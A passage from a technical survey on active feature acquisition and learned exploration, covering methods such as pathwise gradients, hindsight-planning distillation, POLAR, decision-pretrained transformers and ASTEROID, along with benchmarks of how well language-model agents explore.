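Joint training addresses this by updating the predictor on the histories that the policy reaches, which is similar to DAgger's remedy for robots. No expert has to label the new histories, because the training records already contain the outcomes. But the policy keeps changing while the predictor learns, and the predictor gets little practice with tests that the policy avoids. If the predictor can't use a test well, the test looks worthless and the policy may keep avoiding it, much as the greedy lender kept rejecting a good group.

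Training the predictor separately from the policy gives the policy a stable predictor and makes methods easier to compare. If two methods use the same predictor, any difference in accuracy comes from the measurements they chose. AFABench therefore reports results with a shared predictor and with each method's own predictor where it has one. The overall pattern was similar in both cases, although one myopic method did poorly on some datasets with its built-in predictor.

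Recent methods differ in whether they train the predictor on data the policy collects. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) trains its predictor on randomly acquired features and trains the policy in a separate stage. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) also starts with randomly acquired features, but then continues training the predictor on histories that the policy reaches. The random start gives the predictor some experience with every kind of test before the policy begins to narrow the data.

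### Gradients through the whole sequence

Standard policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning run a policy, record the total cost and make the choices from runs with lower totals more likely. This feedback is noisy because the methods use a single total to judge every choice in a run. Aronsson and Chehreghani use the fact that a complete training record already contains the result of every test, so the training procedure can look up what each choice would have revealed. The only obstacle to calculating the effect of a small change is that a test is either ordered or not.

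Their method temporarily replaces these yes-or-no choices with fractions. If $\tilde m_t$ records how much of each test the policy has bought by step $t$, and $\tilde r_t$ contains the weights it now puts on the tests, then

$$\tilde m_{t+1}=\tilde m_t+(1-\tilde m_t)\,\tilde r_t,$$

with a separate calculation for each test. A policy might start by putting a weight of 0.7 on the genetic test and 0.3 on scan A. The final loss now changes smoothly with these weights, so the computer can calculate how a slightly larger weight on the genetic test would affect the diagnosis, including through the later choice of scan. This is a pathwise gradient.

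A test can't be partly ordered, so the method makes whole choices when it runs the policy and uses fractions only to calculate the gradient, which makes the gradient approximate. Training starts with smooth choices and sharpens them in five stages. Aronsson and Chehreghani show that gradients can become unstable if the choices are sharp while the policy is still undecided between tests.

They compared the method with seven others on 12 datasets, of which four were synthetic and designed to contain delayed value, and eight were real. The table gives the average area under the curve of predictive performance against cost, where higher is better. GDFS was the best of the three myopic methods, and GSMRL was the better of the two reinforcement-learning methods.

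| Method | Synthetic, soft budget | Real, soft budget | Synthetic, hard budget | Real, hard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise gradients | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| GDFS | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.686 |
| AACO | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.629 |

Planning made a large difference on the synthetic data, but on the real data, pathwise gradients beat GDFS by only 0.023 under a soft budget and 0.003 under a hard one. This fits AFABench's finding that real datasets often contain little delayed value. The exceptions included two medical datasets, on mortality and breast cancer. On these two, the new method used screening measurements with little immediate predictive value to choose later laboratory or molecular tests, and outperformed the myopic methods.

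GSMRL's results show that reinforcement learning can also learn to plan. GSMRL matched pathwise gradients on the synthetic data but scored lower on images with 784 pixels to choose from. On handwritten digits under a soft budget, it scored 0.652, compared with 0.707 for pathwise gradients and 0.389 for the other reinforcement-learning method.

### Turning plans into supervised targets

Another approach does the planning during training and then uses supervised learning to teach a policy the results. Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, train a separate network for each number of remaining acquisitions:

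1. The first network predicts the final loss if the policy buys one given feature and then stops.
2. The second network considers buying a feature when two purchases remain. Its training target is the lowest loss that the first network predicts after that purchase.
3. Each further network takes its targets from the one before it in the same way.

With three acquisitions left, the policy uses the third network to choose the next feature, then the second network for the one after that, and the first network for the last. In the clinic example, the second network would learn to predict a low final loss for the genetic test, because the policy can then use the first network to choose the right scan.

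Feng and colleagues compared planning with using only the first network at every step. On their own small variant of CUBE-NM, planning raised accuracy from 64.1 to 69.0 percent with two acquisitions. On clothing images with 20 available pixels, it raised accuracy from 39.6 to 49.8 percent with four acquisitions. But on the clothing images, the one-step policy averaged 52.6 percent accuracy over several budgets, barely better than the 52.4 percent from acquiring pixels at random. The gain from planning may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

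On particle-physics data, planning reduced accuracy by nearly 1 percentage point with two or four acquisitions and increased it by about the same amount with eight or sixteen. Feng and colleagues point out that each network learns from the previous network's predictions, so errors can build up. They also list the predictor's random training masks as a limitation.

*Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) plans over every possible subset of measurements, which is practical when measurements come in a few groups. With four optional groups there are only 16 subsets, so a planner can score each subset for every training record and work backwards to find the lowest-cost continuation. A policy then learns to copy the planner's decisions using only the results it would have at that point. If measurement costs change, the planner and the policy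 need updating, but the predictor doesn't.

The planner's access to results that the policy hasn't observed is an advantage, but also a source of error. In the clinic, the planner can select the scan that would give the right answer for each patient, so the genetic test is less useful to it. Suppose the predictor outputs "healthy" when the evidence is evenly balanced. With hindsight, the lowest-cost plans cost 0.15 on average if they start with the genetic test and about 0.14 if they start with scan A. Without hindsight, the costs are 0.20 and 0.25. A policy that copied the hindsight ranking would wrongly start with scan A.

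Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which copying is safe. The true difference in cost between the best action and the next best must be larger than the combined effect of the distortion caused by hindsight, differences between records that look the same to the policy, and errors in copying.

The test used 5,933 weekly records of influenza in US states. Wastewater data were free, and the policy could buy four other kinds of evidence. The score is F1, which combines how often a method detects each epidemic phase when it occurs and how often the method is right when it reports that phase.

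| Method | F1 for epidemic phase | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.983 | 2.18 |
| A version of AACO | 0.879 | 2.36 |
| GDFS | 0.873 | 2.19 |
| Always buy emergency-department data | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| Always buy everything | 0.936 | 4.10 |

The fixed rule of buying only emergency-department data performed nearly as well as the new method at less than half the cost, and it predicted outbreak alerts slightly better. It also easily beat the other two adaptive methods, so the new method's lead over them is weak evidence that planning was necessary here.

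*Learning Source Acquisition Policies by Offline Planning* (Zhao, Xu and Ni, 2026) found that hindsight can also create ties. On the paper's version of CUBE-NM, a planner that sees the whole record scores reading the context and then the right block the same as reading them in the reverse order. Each training label could hold only one first action, so the program used whichever tied action was listed first. Accuracy was 96.4 percent with the original list and 29.5 percent when the context came last.

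Sharing the label equally between tied actions gave 96.5 percent with either list. The context is one of the two tied actions in every record, so it gets an average weight of 0.5. Each of the five blocks is the right one in a fifth of records, so it gets an average weight of 0.1. The policy therefore learns to read the context first.

Zhao and colleagues also used validation data to choose between planning one and two steps ahead on six real datasets, and selected one step in all thirty train-test splits. When the planner looks two steps ahead, a good second acquisition can make up for a poor first one, so the first choices have nearly equal costs. The average difference in cost between the best and second-best choices fell from 0.128–0.285 with one-step planning to 0.002–0.011 with two-step planning, which gave the policy much less to learn from.

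The predictor mattered more than the acquisition rule in these tests. The method averaged 76.0 percent accuracy across the six datasets, compared with 74.6 percent for acquiring measurements in a fixed order. On the diabetes data, the simple predictor that all methods shared was 65.9 percent accurate with the measurements the policy acquired and 79.9 percent accurate with none. Accuracy on the same data was 84.9 percent with the method's own neural-network predictor.

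All three supervised methods train on records with every measurement present. Hospital records contain only the tests that doctors ordered, so training on them brings back the problem of selectively observed data. Feng and colleagues note that training on such records would require further assumptions about why results are missing.

### A policy built on a pretrained model

A policy that learns from raw histories has to learn what the data imply while also learning what to observe next. POLAR, the method Huang and colleagues propose, uses a pretrained tabular model to infer what the data imply. This model is a neural network trained on many synthetic tables. Given a new table of examples with known outcomes, it can predict the outcomes of further cases without more training.

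To make such predictions, the model has to build an internal summary of the data, which POLAR uses as an approximate belief state. For each possible next observation, the model produces a list of numbers that reflects both the data so far and that candidate. A small additional network, the policy head, turns the list into a score, and POLAR selects the candidate with the highest score.

POLAR trains its policy head on acquisition rewards and adapts its pretrained model using only that model's prediction errors on simulated tasks. Performance fell sharply when the acquisition rewards also updated the pretrained model. Keeping the pretrained model fixed worked better than that, but not as well as the standard version. These results favour continuing to train the pretrained model on the new task without using the policy's noisy rewards to do so.

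POLAR's main benefit was that it needed less task-specific training data. In one test, a policy had to locate two hidden sources in a plane by choosing where to take 30 noisy measurements. POLAR slightly outperformed the best earlier method with about a hundredth of the training samples, and beat the best results of two older methods with about a thousandth. These figures don't include the data used to pretrain the tabular model. In another test, POLAR took about 0.03 seconds per decision, compared with 0.004 seconds or less for the other methods, but this delay hardly matters when each experiment takes minutes or days.

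POLAR also did well at Bayesian optimisation. One task was to search a library of more than 260,000 molecules for the one with the best simulated binding to a protein. After training on eight proteins, POLAR found better molecules for six new proteins than the other methods tested. One of those methods used the same pretrained model with a standard myopic rule, so the learned policy head accounts for part of the improvement.

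POLAR's training, however, rewards each choice only for its immediate gain. If $\hat\Phi(D_t)$ is the estimated quality of the data after $t$ observations, the reward for choice $t$ is

$$u_t=\hat\Phi(D_t)-\hat\Phi(D_{t-1}).$$

These rewards add up to the total gain, but an early choice gets no credit for making a later one more useful. In the clinic example, the scan would get all the credit and the genetic test none. Huang and colleagues chose this rule because it makes training simpler and less noisy, but they note that tasks with strongly delayed gains may need a reward that includes later steps. POLAR's results are therefore good evidence that a pretrained model can make acquisition policies easier to learn, but little evidence about whether such a policy would learn the value of the genetic test.

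## Sequence models that act on their own histories

POLAR learned what to observe next from rewards for the information it gained. Records of expert behaviour usually contain what the experts saw and did, but not these rewards. A sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from all the earlier ones, can learn from such records and then do what it predicts an expert would do. But experts often know the answer already, so their records may contain no examples of how to look for it.

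### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a prize hidden in one of two boxes. The same problem arises with three doors. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door A, B or C, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right door. The records list only the door opened and what was behind it, so every record ends with a prize. A model that fits these records perfectly gives each door a probability of one third. If a record shows that the expert opened A, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

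Now suppose the model has to choose and picks A at random. It adds that choice to its history and again predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is still one third, because a random choice reveals nothing about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct it, since the prediction is right when the expert chooses.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ its result. After watching an expert, the right belief about $\theta$ is

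$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\;\underbrace{P(a\mid\theta)}_{\text{expert's choice}}\;P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The middle factor appears because the expert's choice of action depends on $\theta$. When the model chooses the action itself, the factor must be dropped, because that choice doesn't depend on $\theta$. In causal inference, the expert's action is an observation and the model's own action is an intervention, written $do(a)$. The model can learn about $\theta$ from the results of its interventions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

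A bandit example shows how much harm the extra factor can do. One of five options gives a reward 75 percent of the time, and each of the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best option picks it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The table shows how trying an option once changes the odds that it, rather than any given other option, is the best.

| Result of the trial | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
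|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18 times higher | 3 times higher |
| No reward | 2 times higher | 3 times lower |

If the model counts its own choice as evidence, even a failure makes it more confident in the option it picked. Ortega and colleagues compare this method with treating choices as interventions, which is equivalent to Thompson sampling, and show three runs of 20 rounds for each. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong option in two of the three runs, and in one of them it picked the same wrong option 19 times. When it treated them as interventions, it mostly picked the best option by the end of every run.

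The problem disappears if there are no hidden confounders, meaning that the model sees everything that influenced both the expert's choice and the result. If each record included the prize's location, the expert's choice would add no information, and the model would make the same prediction whether it treated that choice as an observation or an intervention. The effect is also small when the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

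Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues recommend letting the model act during training while an expert who knows $\theta$ supplies the right action at each point. Recorded demonstrations lack these labels, so they are not enough in general. DAgger collects labels in a similar way, but it does so to correct the student's copying errors, so it helps less as the student gets better at copying the expert. Delusions arise because the expert knows $\theta$ and the model doesn't, so they occur even when the copy is accurate.

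### Retraining on the model's own attempts

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert during retraining. They used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. A player flips one switch per turn until all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that don't match.

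In a smaller version with three unknown digits, the lock opens when an expert flips all three switches, because the expert wouldn't have flipped them otherwise. If a model without the code flips them one after another, it tries only four of the eight combinations, counting the starting position, so the lock is still closed half of the time. The model trained on experts nevertheless predicts success with a probability close to 100 percent.

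Douglas and colleagues had the trained model play the 15-switch game, labelled its failed attempts as failures and retrained it on the results. Their measure of delusion compares the predicted probability of success with the true one, and 0 means no delusion. Retraining lowered it from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks the model opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A player who flips each of the five uncertain switches once tries 6 of 32 combinations and opens the lock 19 percent of the time, so the retrained model was probably still making about one pass through the switches.

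The expert records were still useful. A model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05 percent of games, because it had not learned the ten fixed digits.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a second error, which can occur even when nothing is hidden. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the records come from random players, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. A model asked to produce a winning game therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win after a first diamond because it would then choose two more.

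The model makes its first choice as if a random player, rather than the model itself, would make the later ones. Retraining it repeatedly on its own winning games raises the share that start with a diamond from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac12$, then $\tfrac23$, then $\tfrac45$. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy if the original policy gives every action some probability. The same error could make a model trained to imitate successful cases tend to avoid a useful genetic test, if most doctors in the records ordered the test and then chose the wrong scan.

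### Best actions as labels for random histories

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, change the training data so that prediction alone leads to exploration. Their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) uses the neural-network design behind most language models. It trains on many simulated tasks:

1. Draw a task at random, such as a bandit problem with five options.
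2. Generate a history of actions and rewards, choosing the actions without using the answer.
3. Label the history with the best action, which the researchers can calculate because they created the task.
4. Train the model to predict the label from the history.

On a new task, the model starts with an empty history. It draws an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the action and its result to the history, and repeats. Its parameters stay fixed, so all learning about the new task comes from the growing history.

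With three doors, consider all the training histories that show only that A was empty. The label is B in half of them and C in the other half, so the model learns to choose B or C with equal probability. In general, the share of labels that name action $a$ after history $h$ approaches

$$P(a\text{ is best}\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(a\text{ is best}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid h).$$

Choosing actions with these probabilities is posterior sampling, so the model explores.

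DPT avoids the delusion because the expert supplies only the label, while the actions in the history depend only on earlier results. Lee and colleagues call this condition "compliance". Their proof also requires the training histories to cover every kind of history the model will see later, and assumes the model fits the training distribution exactly.

On new five-option bandit problems, DPT's regret after 500 rounds matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. On problems with linear rewards, it nearly matched LinUCB without being given the features. Its training histories there came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the linear structure, so the model learned to explore better than the method that generated its data. DPT also worked about as well when a trained reinforcement-learning agent supplied the labels and histories, instead of an optimal policy and random choices.

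The coverage condition is much harder to meet when an attempt takes many steps. Random choices rarely reach a distant reward, so most training histories contain no information about where it is. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, found that training improved when, after an initial phase, the transformer's own choices generated two thirds of the histories.

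### ASTEROID and the student's own histories

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, apply this idea to robots and other long tasks. Their method, ASTEROID, trains a student that can't see the hidden facts with the help of an expert that can:

1. Train a first student on the expert's attempts, with no earlier attempts as context.
2. In round $k$, draw a task and let the current student make $k$ attempts at it.
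3. Have the expert perform the same task.
4. Add the pair to the training data, with the student's attempts as the history and the expert's actions as the labels.
5. Retrain the student on all the data and start the next round.

The table shows the result with three doors, where each attempt opens one door.

| Student | Success on first try | After one failure | After two failures | Average tries needed |
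|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| After round 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.3 |
| After round 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The round 1 student can use only its latest attempt, so after two failures it may return to the first door. The round 2 student can use both attempts. The expert never searches, but its labels change with the student's history because each failure rules out some possible tasks.

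ASTEROID trains the student to copy the expert's whole path instead of correcting every step the student takes. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be ten steps to the left or ten to the right. If each step of the student's walk were labeled, half the labels at every position would point left and half right. A student that followed them would move at random and take 100 steps on average to reach either end. On the expert's own paths, a first step to the left is always followed by nine more, so a student trained on those paths reaches one end in ten steps. Within an attempt, the student in effect counts its own first step as evidence about the goal. This delusion is useful here because it keeps the student moving in one direction until it reaches an end and finds out whether the goal is there.

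Poddar and colleagues compare the student with exact posterior sampling over $K$ attempts. Suppose a student trained on fixed histories has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on those histories. Its errors can compound as in behaviour cloning, so its error bound in attempt $k$ is $k\varepsilon$. If the student trains on its own histories and its average error on them is $\varepsilon$, this compounding disappears. The bounds on the total error are

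$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\varepsilon=\frac{K(K+1)}2\,\varepsilon}_{\text{fixed histories: order }\varepsilon K^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{K\varepsilon}_{\text{own histories: order }\varepsilon K}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 attempts, these bounds are 2.1 and 0.2, where a single attempt can earn at most 1. The bound for fixed histories applies when posterior sampling generated them, and random histories can be worse. Both figures are only upper bounds, and the two training methods may not reach the same $\varepsilon$.

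The theory assumes that the student chooses its actions without access to the hidden facts and that the training data cover the histories it reaches. It also assumes that a wrong guess doesn't reduce the reward in later attempts, which excludes a robot that breaks something it needs later. The proof that the student matches posterior sampling exactly further assumes that the model can represent that policy and that training finds the best fit. The linear error bound relaxes the assumption about training.

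The researchers tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, including grid searches, mazes, a simulated house and robot arms. It earned about twice the return of other methods with the same number of attempts and needed up to 100 times fewer training interactions than reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, a robot had to find and lift a cube using only touch and its previous actions. ASTEROID succeeded about 92 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for behaviour cloning. The researchers also report a 40 percent improvement over behaviour cloning on a real arm with its cameras off, but they ran only ten trials of each method.

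ASTEROID needs an expert that performs well when it can see the hidden facts. For a robot peg-insertion task, training that expert took about eight hours of simulated reinforcement learning. The student also depends on new tasks being similar to the training tasks. In a navigation test, it achieved 99 percent of the best return when goals were as far from the start as in training, but only 41 percent when they were about 40 percent farther away.

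A more basic limitation is that the student can't learn to gather information in ways the expert never would. A doctor who already knew the diagnosis would have no reason to order the genetic test, so the test would never appear among the labels. ASTEROID can learn to try plausible answers one after another, but not to take a step that only provides information.

### How well language models explore

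Poddar and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the peg task, using a camera on the robot's wrist that showed only part of the table. Claude wrote short programs to control the robot and succeeded about 50 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for ASTEROID. The researchers conclude that frontier models cannot use their history to explore. But when nothing was hidden, Claude succeeded about 65 percent of the time and the expert 90 percent. Most of the 28-point gap probably reflects difficulty in controlling the robot, since Claude trailed by 25 points even when it had no need to explore.

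Simpler tasks give clearer evidence of too little exploration. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree or the best solution to a logic puzzle. Each task contained attractive but inferior answers. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85 percent of the best possible score on the curve, 58 percent on the tree and 68 percent on the puzzle. Simple programs reached 94, 94 and 77 percent respectively. The program for the curve spread 80 percent of its queries across the whole range, then used the rest near the best point it had found.

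The researchers closely examined examples from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which often settled on an early find and searched around it. Splitting the same number of queries between several independent runs improved results across models. Splitting queries can't beat the best possible single run, so the gain shows that the models' single runs were far from optimal. GPT-5 ran without its extended reasoning mode, but smaller models that used one also fell short.

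Misleading words can also cause a model to stop exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They scaled regret so that 0 means always picking the best option and 1 means always picking the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had regret of 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as a UCB rule. OLMo 3.1 32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47.

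In a clothing-recommendation version, the researchers swapped the labels "Highest" and "Lowest". Regret rose to 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for OLMo, but only to 0.22 for Gemini, though Gemini's reached 0.56 when the misleading labels drew on general knowledge about clothes. These models had settled on an option because of its name before trying the alternatives. Negative rewards made the models explore much more, even when the differences between options were the same.

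Stronger models have done better on some tests of search. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six agents that search websites for information. As the number of similar but wrong items grew, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI lost about 10 percent of their original success at finding the right one, while the others lost 26 to 49 percent. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments, Claude Opus 5 found every target in at least one trial. Most other systems found useful solutions but missed some of the alternatives.

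A poor result can mean that an agent didn't look for the right information or couldn't use what it found. *ExplorationBench* (2026) helps separate these causes by testing models in artificial worlds with unfamiliar rules. In one condition, a model explores for four rounds and then answers questions. In another, it gets the complete rules at the start. The table gives the scores in percent, with three exploration runs per row.

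| Model and world | Exploring, average | Exploring, worst to best | Given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, first world | 73.5 | 49.0 to 89.0 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, first world | 39.7 | 6.2 to 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, second world | 75.9 | 69.5 to 79.5 | 96.7 |

Both models could use the rules well once they had them. After its best exploration, Gemini did about as well as when it was told the rules, but on average it did only half as well, so its main weakness in that world was that it discovered the rules inconsistently. Discovery involves both choosing tests and working out the rules from the results, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

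Two other studies look more directly at information seeking. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) quizzed agents about their environments and found that too little exploration limited their knowledge more than poor retrieval from memory did. The researchers suggest that agents trained to finish tasks quickly have little incentive to explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), various models explored an environment without a task, and then the same small model, Qwen3-4B, used what each had found. Because Qwen3-4B stayed the same, differences in its success came from the exploration. The exploring models missed many important places and objects, and poor exploration sometimes made Qwen3-4B perform worse than it did with no exploration at all.

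Agents can also fail to use evidence they already have. *OPINE-World* (2026) removed the part of its system that directs exploration, then examined the agent's failures in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. In three games, the agent kept testing familiar objects after they had stopped being useful. In two others, it had already tested objects of the same kind but didn't use the results. More exploration would help in the first three games, but in the other two the agent needs to make better use of its history.

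Collecting more data doesn't guarantee discovery either. *Unsatz* (2026) tested agents on scientific discovery in 80 worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. DeepSeek and Kimi used about 90 percent of their budgets, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93 percent, but solved about a third as many worlds. Stopping too early doesn't explain that gap, so they must have chosen less informative experiments, learned less from the results, or both.
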